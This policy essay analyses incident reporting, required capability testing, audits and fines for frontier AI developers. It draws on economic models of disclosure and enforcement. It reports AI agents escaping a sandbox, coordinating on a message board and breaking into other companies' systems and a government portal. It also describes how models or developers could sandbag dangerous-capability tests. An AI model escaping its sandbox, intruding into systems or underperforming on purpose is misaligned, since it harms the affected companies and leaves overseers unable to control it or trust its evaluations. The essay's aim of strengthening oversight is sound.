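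Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting burden to the event. A light duty can cover a wide range of events, with developers combining minor ones into aggregated, anonymous reports, while severe events require details. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, also considers how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. For AI agents, a workable rule might be to require an urgent report whenever an agent touches a system that its developer does not own. Other incidents would go into a quarterly table of counts, where a regulator could still notice a sudden rise. Under that rule, an escape like the one in late May might only be counted in the table, so sandbox escapes should probably require urgent reports too.

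Periodic reports avoid the problem of the trigger because they fall due whether or not anything has gone wrong. The US Commerce Department proposed such a duty in September 2024, under an executive order President Biden had signed the year before. Each quarter, a developer would have told the department whether it planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department would then have sent questions, including some about the results of safety tests, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. A developer knows how much computing it plans to use, so nobody would have had to judge whether a model was dangerous before the duty began. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

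For disclosure, the Commerce proposal was better designed than the laws that followed, because it would have required developers to report the test results themselves. Its main weakness was that a dangerous ability can arise in a model below the threshold or be discovered between quarterly reports. California has kept part of the idea by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty rewards a company for skipping the assessment unless the law also sets a minimum standard for it. They also cite METR's argument that reporting on a fixed schedule removes the incentive to rush assessments just before a launch.

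### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed in full, gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, The Next Web reports.

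When a reporting deadline starts running can matter far more than how long it is. Suppose all these rules covered an agent's escape from its sandbox. OpenAI says only that a team noticed the escape in late May, so the table uses the latest possible date, 31 May, and compares it with 20 July, when the company connected its agents to Hugging Face.

| Time allowed | Due if the clock starts on 31 May | Due if it starts on 20 July |
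|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 3 June | 23 July |
| 5 days | 5 June | 25 July |
| 15 days | 15 June | 4 August |

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before every deadline in the right-hand column. Every date in the middle column falls more than three weeks before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Shortening California's deadline from 15 days to three would have made the report due 12 days earlier, while counting from the first observation would have made it due 50 days earlier.

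OpenAI's explanation shows why companies would resist the earlier date. The leaders who dealt with the security incident in July were not the team that saw the message board in May, and they did not know about the board or understand what the agents were using it for. A reporting deadline that runs from the moment the leadership understands what has happened gives a badly organised company more time than a well-organised one. If the deadline runs from the moment any employee sees something, companies will have to build a channel that carries such observations to the person who files reports. This would be a real burden, but such a channel would also have helped OpenAI stop the attack.

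American securities law takes a middle course. Under the rule Merken and Scarcella describe, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The company makes that decision itself, so the rules also forbid it from delaying unreasonably.

Developers disclosing voluntarily have taken longer than any of these deadlines allow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of the company's AI agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings before its investigation ended. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

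A very early report will contain mistakes. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose that developers send a simple notice first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the emergency. The notice need not explain anything, but it lets the regulator warn others and makes it harder for the developer to stay silent later.

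### Who receives the report

Even a willing developer needs to know whom to contact, and the recipient has to be able to act. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox. In California, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Arnold and Llerena doubt that state agencies have the expertise or standing to handle national security threats, and they criticise state laws that limit what agencies may share from developers' internal risk assessments. A report that stays in one state office burdens the developer nearly as much as one that reaches people who can use it.

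*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, proposed a single federal coordinator to receive reports of dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities useful for both good and harm, from developers or outside testers. The coordinator would pass each report to the agencies able to prepare a defence, so that health officials learned of findings about pathogens and the people who protect networks learned of findings about hacking. The idea came from software security, where people who find a flaw report it privately so that someone can repair it before attackers learn of it. Kolt and colleagues made a broader proposal the same year, in which developers would report safety information to government, other companies and civil society.

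These proposals suit capability findings better than any of the incident laws do, because a coordinator can act before anyone is hurt. They did not explain why a developer would report a finding that threatened its launch. Two years later, according to Merken and Scarcella, the United States still had no general requirement that companies disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discovered it, although a bill in Congress would require reports of attempts to evade human oversight.

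Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a narrower agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Unlike the incident laws, the agreement explicitly covers capability findings, but it is unclear how the companies use it. It is also odd that a developer's rivals are the only recipients of findings that could delay its launch.

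Every extra recipient of a report raises the chance of a leak. Reports may contain trade secrets or, more dangerously, instructions for causing harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws, including one in Artifactory, which other companies also use. An agency holding the full details of such flaws from every large lab would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Few recipients need everything, however. The maker of the faulty software needs the details of the flaw. A regulator needs to know that a model found and used it, and how much help the model had. The public can wait for most details until a fix is released. A biological finding may have no fix, so the dangerous details might have to stay at the lab, where a cleared inspector could read them.

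### What the report must contain

Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI could have met that standard with a paragraph saying that some agents had left a sandbox and entered another company's systems. Arnold and Llerena list what such a paragraph would leave out: how strong the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how the models differed from the public versions, how hard it was to stop them, and whether the company had seen anything similar before. Answering the last point would have revealed the late-May escape.

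OpenAI's August account shows how much more other labs can learn from a fuller report than from a date and a summary. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents kept working on problems that looked impossible, and some took increasing risks. Other developers can act on that immediately by giving their agents an acceptable way to give up.

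GovAI would have the law specify which data developers must preserve. OpenAI could reconstruct the attack because it still had records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Had it deleted them after each test, even an honest report would have lacked detail. Developers have a reason to keep as little as the law allows, because storing records costs money and a court may later order the company to hand them over. The rule therefore has to specify which records developers must keep, such as the prompts, the tools and token budget, the agents' actions and any alerts, and for how long. A requirement to keep "relevant" logs would let the developer decide which ones qualify, though it has the most to lose from them.

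GovAI also recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, so that a victim like Hugging Face knows whom to ask. It calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face case at OpenAI's invitation, which the EU's reporting rules would not have required. Developers would also have to plan fixes, someone would check that they had made them, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. Alongside these measures, GovAI would test legal protection for developers that report early, because a detailed report gives regulators, and anyone who sues, far more to use against the company that wrote it.

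## Stopping developers from avoiding the tests

A duty to report findings can discourage a lab from testing, because a lab that finds nothing has nothing to report.

Suppose a lab could test, before a launch, whether its model helps people make pathogens. The test costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of finding a danger. A danger that becomes known costs the lab $50 million, and a clean result earns it $10 million by reassuring customers. If the lab must disclose whatever it finds, it expects to gain 0.7 × $10 million = $7 million from clean results and lose 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million from dangerous ones. After paying for the test, the lab would be $10 million worse off on average, so it doesn't test.

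Now suppose the lab may stay silent, and outsiders take silence to mean that it hasn't tested. The lab then loses nothing from a dangerous result, so the test is worth 7 − 2 = 5 million. It runs the test and publishes the result only if it is clean. The lab therefore finds the danger but tells no one, whereas under a duty to disclose nobody would have found it.

### What silence costs a lab

Customers may be less trusting than that. If their suspicion costs each silent lab $10 million, testing is worth $2 million (7 − 3 − 2) and not testing loses $10 million, so the advantage of testing rises from $5 million to $12 million. Customers who work this out will conclude that every lab tests and that a silent one has found a danger. Silence then costs the full $50 million. The lab would still rather test and disclose, at an average loss of $10 million, than skip the test and lose $50 million.

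Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied this situation with free tests. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *How to Sell Hard Information*, summarise the result: sellers test and disclose everything when disclosure is voluntary, but don't test at all when the law requires them to publish any results they have. The duty backfires because it lets customers assume that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they stop punishing it for its silence.

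Real tests cost money, and outsiders don't know how much. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) models sellers whose testing costs differ and are known only to themselves. Some sellers don't test because it is too expensive, and sellers with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for them, as in Dye's model. Shavell still concludes that sellers should have to disclose, because they test too much when they are free to stay silent. But the model assumes that sellers capture the whole gain from each sale, so under a duty to disclose they already test whenever the information is worth its cost to society.

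Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, drop that assumption. In their model, firms share the gains from testing with customers, so they usually test too little when they must disclose the results. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Firms test more when they are allowed to stay silent, and the extra good news they publish can outweigh the bad news they hide, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better.

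That looks like a poor trade for AI, because the public mainly needs the bad news, which labs would go on withholding. Still, a voluntary rule has one advantage, which is that a lab that knows about a danger can block the relevant requests without telling anyone.

### Labs that already suspect something

A lab usually has some idea of what a test will show, because its staff have watched the model during training. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that Shavell's result assumes sellers and buyers start with the same knowledge. Their example is a homeowner who suspects, after ten years in a house, that there is water under the foundations. If the law would make the owner show a surveyor's report to buyers, the owner may choose not to hire a surveyor, so that buyers assume the house is average.

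The same thing happens in the pathogen example. If the lab thinks the chance of danger is p, a test whose result it must disclose is worth 10(1 − p) − 50p − 2 million dollars, or 8 − 60p. Testing is therefore worthwhile only when p is below about 13%. A lab that puts the chance at 5% expects to gain $5 million by testing, and one that puts it at 30% expects to lose $10 million. So a duty to disclose, on its own, leads labs to test the models they are least worried about.

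Bar-Gill and Porat consider a compromise in which the seller must disclose, but only after the sale. Suppose a lab that reports after launch keeps $30 million of its $50 million, so disclosure costs it $20 million. The test is then worth 7 − 6 − 2 = −1 million dollars, so it is almost worth running. But customers would get the model before the warning, and while a lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

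### Why strict liability removes the conflict in theory

Polinsky and Shavell also consider *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for the harm its products do whether or not it was at fault. Customers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is, so information about the risk doesn't change how much they buy at a given price. Publishing good or bad news therefore neither helps nor hurts the firm, which makes mandatory and voluntary disclosure equivalent. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to know its future liability to set its price.

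Negligence law doesn't have this effect. It makes a firm liable only if the firm took too little care in making the product. In the model, firms take just enough care to escape liability, customers bear the remaining harm, and disclosing and testing conflict again.

The equivalence also fails if customers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals. The law then has to deny compensation to careless customers, or they would have no reason to take care. But this change favours disclosure, because a firm that pays for accidents wants its customers to know which precautions to take.

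Under strict liability, an AI lab would probably test a model mainly to find out whether it needs repair. Say the model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model would do $60 million of harm, a repair costs $20 million and the test costs $2 million. The test is then worth 0.3 × (60 − 20) − 2 = $10 million to the lab, even if it has to publish the result. But if the lab can pay only $25 million before going bankrupt, the test is worth 0.3 × (25 − 20) − 2 = −$0.5 million. And if victims can trace the harm to the lab only one time in four, the lab expects to pay $15 million for a dangerous model, which is less than the repair costs, so it gains nothing from testing.

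In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms worry only about customers. An AI lab also faces a regulator that may delay a launch after reading the lab's report, and compensating customers doesn't remove that risk. So strict liability can strengthen the incentive to test, but it probably can't replace a duty to test.

### Requiring the test

Polinsky and Shavell write that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should make them disclose everything they find. But regulators seldom know enough to control testing that well. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

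Even a crude minimum testing requirement stops developers from using ignorance as an excuse. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, observes that customers usually catch a firm that exaggerates its quality but rarely catch one that falsely says it doesn't know, because the firm can always claim it never ran the test. If the law requires the test, a firm that says this is admitting that it broke the law.

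This means that a much smaller penalty can deter a lab from skipping a test than from hiding a finding. An inspector who asks for a required log and doesn't get one can detect the violation without an informant. If discovery is certain, a fine of just over $10 million is enough to make the lab in the example run the test. That is about a fiftieth of the penalty needed to deter hiding a finding when the chance of discovery is one in ten, but still ten times California's maximum fine.

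The regulator should also have a say in which test the lab runs. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to settle on simple pass/fail certificates, and that a planner can get more information at a lower testing cost by raising the standard for a pass.

A fixed schedule, with tests due before each release and once a quarter, prevents a lab that begins to suspect a danger from putting off the test until after the launch. The lab can still train a stronger model the day after a test, so the schedule needs to include an extra test whenever a lab starts using a substantially stronger model internally.

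### Liability for what the lab should have known

Courts can also treat a lab that failed to run a reasonable test as if it had known the result. Suppose the penalty is $200 million and a danger has a one-in-four chance of being discovered. A lab that skips the test then expects to lose 0.3 × 0.25 × $200 million = $15 million. Testing and reporting would cost it only $10 million, so it tests.

The lab can't avoid this penalty by staying ignorant, and the legislature doesn't have to list the tests in advance. But discovery is less likely when there is no log to find, because someone outside the lab has to demonstrate the danger. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, skipping the test costs the lab an average of $6 million, and it goes back to skipping it. Courts also judge after the harm has happened, when the need for the test looks more obvious than it did beforehand.

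Liability can also discourage labs from keeping records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies tend to suppress documentation of dangers when the law doesn't require it, because the documents could be used to hold them accountable. It proposes requiring the records and letting outsiders scrutinise them, so that a lab with poor documentation looks worse than one that documented a problem and dealt with it.

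### Outside testers and a price on weak effort

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to avoid a bad result, but they depend on the developer for access. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a developer could *sandbag*, or deliberately get a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. It could put too little effort into elicitation, leave out tests or results, give external testers a weaker version of the model or one trained to refuse, or make the model unlearn an ability before the test. The paper asks how developers could prove that the model they release is the one the evaluators saw. It would help to take a fingerprint of the model's weights at the test and check it again at release.

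Competitors might test each other's models. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) analyses markets in which a firm can get a rival's product blocked by showing that it breaks the rules. Relying on such tests works best with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and high quality, which roughly describes frontier AI. If the regulator does its own testing, competitors test less, and firms may put less effort into complying. But rivals can test only models that are on sale, with their safeguards switched on, so somebody with inside access still has to test unreleased models.

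In Haghpanah and colleagues' model, a private testing company best protects its revenue by making its tests imprecise and charging clients a fee to disclose their scores. The regulator, rather than the testing company, should therefore choose the test, and it should forbid fees that depend on whether the client discloses the score.

The regulator could also penalise weak elicitation directly, by retesting a sample of models and charging each lab according to the gap between its score and the regulator's. The regulator would have to use only methods that were publicly known when the lab ran its test, so that it doesn't fine honest labs for failing to invent a technique.

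### Telling a weak test from an honest negative

The best single clue to whether a low score is a false negative is how it changes with the token budget. According to *More compute, more capability* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026), a score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound. One recent model could reliably do hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours when given 50 million.

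The pattern of failures also helps show whether a negative result is believable. Tasks that take people longer require more tokens, so a small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. If the model was still making progress on those tasks when it hit the limit, the budget was too small. If it stopped early, or kept repeating the same mistake with plenty of tokens left, the negative result is more believable.

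An assessor can't always require a lab to keep raising the test budget until scores level off. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that on hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget raised success by about the same amount. In such cases, it makes more sense to ask for as much effort as a serious attacker could afford. Runs of up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 each on average, so a lab saves little money by stopping at 2 million tokens, and an attacker with $10,000 could make about a thousand of the longer runs.

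Some companies already accept this principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework 75% for its elicitation commitments, which include extra training, added tools and effort matched to attackers' resources. The framework lost marks because it doesn't specify what resources it assumes attackers would have.

The choice of test can also mislead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, explains that a test can "rule out" a danger if it is much easier than the real task. Its example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly can't guide someone through the real work, while a higher score calls for more testing. A lab that wants to look safe has a reason to pick a very hard test instead,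 because its model will probably fail, even though the failure will prove little.

Most of the requests below come from the same standard.

| Ask the lab for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Scores at several token budgets | A single budget, or a score still rising at the limit |
| The exact model version and active safeguards | An older version, or one trained to refuse |
| Tools, prompts and extra training used | Less effort than a likely attacker could make |
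| The "rule out" score and the date the lab set it | A threshold chosen after the results came in |
| The number of tasks and attempts, and how the lab chose them | An unexplained selection from a longer test |
| The time allowed for interpreting results before launch | Results that arrived the day before |

STREAM grades how well a lab reports its tests, so a lab could get full marks for perfectly describing a weak test. An assessor with access can check the test itself by running the lab's set-up on a model already known to have the ability. If the set-up doesn't detect the ability in that model, a negative result on the new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

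In 2024, before most of this evidence existed, Barnett and Thiergart proposed that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. A developer would have to argue that it had considered every relevant threat, that a model unable to do the test tasks couldn't do the real ones, and that its elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the arguments, and development would stop if they were too weak. This would give developers a reason to test. If an untested model can't launch, the lab in the example loses its $50 million launch by skipping the test, but loses an average of only $10 million by testing.

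Barnett and Thiergart thought a lab might be able to argue that its tests bring out any capability a human attacker could misuse, because it can give its evaluators more access than attackers will have. They did not yet see a way to make that argument about the risks of a model acting on its own, because the model might underperform on purpose.

### State laws that leave the test to the lab

California's SB 53 requires confidential quarterly risk reports on internal use, and New York's RAISE Act will require them too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) judges that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in these reports. It notes that SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce these risks, but doesn't directly require outside evaluation.

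A lab can avoid bad news without lying by testing less, and a law that enforces whatever a company promises gives it a reason to promise little. Suppose one lab's framework promises to run hacking tests on a model without refusal training, using 50 million tokens per task, and a rushed team stops at 30 million. Another lab promises "appropriate testing" and uses 1 million. The first lab has broken its published commitments, even though it learned much more than the second lab, which kept its own.

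Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to update reporting rules. Agencies could use the same power to set a minimum standard for tests, so that a lab that had run none could no longer satisfy the state with a short summary. For hacking, a rule might require a lab to test the strongest version of its model that it uses internally, without refusal training, at several budgets up to what a well-funded attacker could afford. The lab would also have to keep the logs and list its planned tests beforehand, much as drug companies register trials.

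### Required tests can become a ritual

Once a test is compulsory, labs have an incentive to get good at passing it. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and AI companies that tried several variants of a model to get a better benchmark score. A fixed test also goes out of date quickly. AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, hacking ability has grown about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the law set a low token budget, the test would miss part of that growth. Worse, a lab that has passed the official test can tell a court that it did everything required. Its best researchers may also spend their time on paperwork instead of looking for new dangers.

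These are good reasons not to rely on the required test alone. If passing it is no defence in court, a lab that ignores an obvious further test can still be liable for what it should have known. The regulator can specify the method but keep the tasks secret, and it can raise the budget as tokens get cheaper. These measures don't fully prevent gaming. But if testing is optional and findings must be disclosed, the lab in the pathogen example does no test at all. Even an outdated test produces logs that a regulator can compare across labs and give to someone with better methods.

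The objection is stronger for biology than for hacking. An agent can run an attack and see at once whether it worked, so a regulator can write new hacking tasks and score them automatically. Finding out whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen may take a laboratory and months of work, so a regulator under pressure will be tempted to settle for a multiple-choice test.

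## Setting audits and penalties

Test logs deter a lab from hiding a finding only if an outsider may read them and the lab faces a penalty for what they reveal. The reporting condition depends on the chance of discovery, q, multiplied by the penalty, F, so frequent audits with modest fines can deter as well as rare audits with very large ones.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), asked which mix of detection and punishment costs society least. Catching offenders takes police, lawyers and judges, and in 1965 American governments spent about $2,000 per arrest for a major felony. A fine costs society almost nothing, because the money only changes hands. So if offenders care only about their average loss, a government saves money by cutting the chance of conviction towards zero and raising the fine to match. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give an example in *Public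 Enforcement of Law*. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both cost the offender $1,000 on average, but the second needs far fewer inspectors. By that logic, the regulator in the running example should catch one hidden finding in a hundred and fine the developer $5 billion.

This is poor advice for AI, mainly because detection is cheap when there are only a handful of frontier developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's research that autumn with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. A regulator could repeat a study of that size at every large lab each quarter for much less than one $50 million secret is worth. The bigger drawback is that more outsiders would see trade secrets.

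Becker also cites studies of American felonies in which the chance of conviction affected crime more than the severity of the punishment did. He inferred that criminals like risk. Executives may behave the same way for a different reason, since a launch earns them a bonus this year while shareholders pay the fine several years later. If so, doubling q deters them more than doubling F.

How large F should be depends on what the fine is for. Polinsky and Shavell's basic formula divides the harm by the chance of detection, so someone who does $1,000 of harm and faces a 25% chance of detection pays $4,000 if caught. People will then still break the rule whenever they gain more than $1,000 from it, but a duty to report should hold even when hiding a finding is very profitable. Such a duty is closer to their model of liability for fault, in which people can escape the fine by taking a required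 precaution. If the precaution costs $700, any fine above $2,800 makes them take it at the same 25% chance of detection, and a much higher fine does no harm because they can avoid it by taking the precaution. The regulator therefore needs only a rough estimate of H, which can err on the high side, and doesn't have to estimate the damage a hidden finding might do. However, if an auditor might mistake an overlooked log for a concealed one, a ruinous fine will push honest labs into reporting every trivial anomaly.

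### Which reports to audit

A lender faces a similar problem when a borrower says that business has been bad, because checking the books costs money. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) showed that a lender can do well by asking for a fixed repayment and checking only the borrowers who say they can't make it. Borrowers who pay in full have nothing to gain by lying. Two later models, Kim Border and Joel Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), use random checks, because a modest chance of a large penalty is enough to deter a liar.

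For a developer, the convenient report is "nothing found", so audits should concentrate there. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how often to check each kind of report:

chance of audit = (C − c) / (M − c)

Here c is what a report costs the person who files it, C is the cost of the most damaging report, and M is the most a liar can lose in total. Suppose M is $250 million, reporting a serious finding costs the developer $50 million, and reporting a moderate one costs $20 million.

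| Report | Cost of filing it | Chance of audit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | $0 | 20% |
| Moderate finding | $20 million | 13% |
| Serious finding | $50 million | 0% |

A developer with a serious finding now expects to lose about $50 million whatever it files. For instance, if it reports the finding as moderate, it loses $20 million immediately and has a 13% chance of losing another $230 million, which adds about $30 million on average. An audited developer that told the truth pays nothing extra, and Mookherjee and Png would even reward it.

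A regulator should not follow the table too literally. It should occasionally check confessions too, because a lab may exaggerate its AI's hacking ability to impress customers, even though nobody in the model falsely confesses to the worst finding. Audit dates should also be random, because a lab that expects the auditor in March can put off an awkward test until April.

### What an audit can find

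The table assumes that an audit always finds what the developer has hidden. Leaving aside insiders and other outsiders, q is really a product:

q = chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the hidden item

If audits find only half of what developers hide, the regulator has to audit 40% of the "nothing found" reports instead of 20%. If audits find less than a fifth, a $250 million penalty is too small even if the regulator audits every developer.

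With so few developers, the regulator can audit them all, and q then depends on how good the audits are. Suppose a lab produces 2,000 test logs a quarter and an auditor has time to read 100, chosen at random. If the finding appears in only one log, the auditor has a 5% chance of seeing it. If it left traces in 20, the chance is about 64%. It therefore helps a great deal to give auditors access to other records where a real finding would leave traces, such as staff messages, bug reports and the minutes of launch meetings. A lab can respond by keeping the finding out of writing, but then its engineers will struggle to fix the problem.

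A regulator can estimate how much its auditors miss by having someone at the lab plant dummy findings before the audit, much as airports test luggage screeners with fake weapons. If the auditors find 6 of 20, their detection rate for dummies is about 30%. Their rate for real findings is probably lower, because a lab would try harder to conceal those.

Outsiders without access can find much less. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None published enough for outsiders to verify that the model it served was the one described in its safety documents, and six had terms of service that may discourage outside testing. So an outsider who finds a dangerous ability in the public version of a model can't easily show that the developer's own test must have found it too.

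### How large the fine has to be

If a developer gains $50 million by hiding a finding, a $1 million fine can't deter it even if q is 1, because it still keeps $49 million. If q is 0.2, the penalty has to be at least $250 million. The table applies the same test to the maximum fines in three laws, assuming that hiding the finding breaks each law and that the developer loses only the fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery needed |
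|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No chance is high enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 8.3%, on a turnover of $20 billion |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, so a fine that size would deter it from hiding a finding to gain $50 million only if the chance of discovery were above about 8.3% (50 divided by 600). But the maximum depends on the company's turnover, not on what it gains by hiding the finding. A company with a turnover below about $1.7 billion faces a fine of less than $50 million, so it could profit from hiding the same finding even if discovery were certain.

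Large companies can gain much more by hiding a finding. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so a finding that delays its main model by a month could cost it far more than $50 million. If hiding the finding is worth $1 billion, the European maximum penalty is also too small to deter the developer, however good the audits are.

A penalty set as a multiple of the gain avoids this problem. Five times the gain is enough whenever q is at least 20%, whether the secret is worth $50 million or $1 billion. But the gain is hard to prove, because a court has to estimate what the developer would have lost by reporting, and litigation over that estimate could take years.

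F includes everything the developer loses, so the fine can be smaller than F. If discovery also forces the developer to give back its $50 million, a fine of $200 million is enough at a q of 0.2. Lost contracts and customers reduce the necessary fine further. But a $1 million fine adds little to the deterrent at any plausible level of those losses, so in California and New York almost all the deterrence has to come from customers, investors and private lawsuits.

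### Firms that can't pay and fines that nobody imposes

Polinsky and Shavell treat an offender's wealth as the ceiling on any fine, so only a higher q can deter a developer that can't pay a large enough fine. The regulator needs a q of 25% for a start-up worth $200 million and 50% for one worth $100 million. Small firms therefore need the most auditing, even though regulators usually have the least reason to watch them closely.

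The regulator could instead require small developers to post a bond or buy insurance before they train a large model. Insurance helps only if the insurer checks the developer's tests, since otherwise the insurer just pays the developer's fine for staying silent. The regulator could also penalize executives personally. Polinsky and Shavell argue that prison makes sense only once a fine has taken everything the offender has, because prisons cost the public money and fines don't. A lab that can't pay its full fine meets that condition, though banning its executives from the industry would cost the public less than imprisoning them.

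Rich companies may also escape the maximum fine because, as Becker notes, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Suppose one in five hidden findings comes to light, and courts always impose a $250 million fine when one does. A developer that hides a finding then loses $50 million on average. If the legislature raises the fine to $1 billion and courts then convict in only one in six of the cases that come to light, the average loss falls to about $33 million.

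Regulators also have good reasons to reserve the maximum penalty for the worst conduct. If the fine for filing a report a week late is the same as the fine for deleting the logs, a developer that has missed the deadline risks no larger fine by deleting them. Economists call the need to keep heavier penalties for worse conduct *marginal deterrence*, and it is also an argument for fining developers less when they come forward on their own. The penalty that matters in the reporting condition is the average that discovered developers actually pay, which is likely to be well below the maximum.

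So far that average is hard to estimate. In May 2026, OpenAI published the safety framework that SB 53 requires, promising to rate each new model from one to three on four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of these ratings. SB 53 obliges developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the Midas Project, the watchdog that had also complained about OpenAI's February coding model, alleged at least three violations.

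OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had openly given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for hacking. That makes it hard to accuse OpenAI of hiding Astra's hacking ability. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger the summer's escapes had made most urgent.

Nobody needed an audit to notice the missing ratings, so q was 1. Even if a court agreed that there were three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. As of early December 2026, no fine under SB 53 was publicly known.

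The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. In December it was still assessing what OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their summer incidents. This doesn't prove that enforcement is lax, because both laws are new and large regulatory cases often take years. Still, a developer deciding in December whether to hide a finding had no past penalty to deter it.

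### Who picks and pays the auditor

Finding a hidden item raises q only if the auditor reports it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to get an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

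The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. The experimenters randomly assigned auditors to the other plants and paid these auditors a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers went back to check a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

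Auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the experimenters' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more honestly under the new arrangement, so the result can't simply reflect a difference between honest and dishonest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

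The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, where their fees came from and how their work was checked at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered most. It does show that an audit can be of little use when the client controls the auditor's income. If AI auditors behaved like the ones the plants hired, a regulator that estimated q by counting audits would badly overestimate it.

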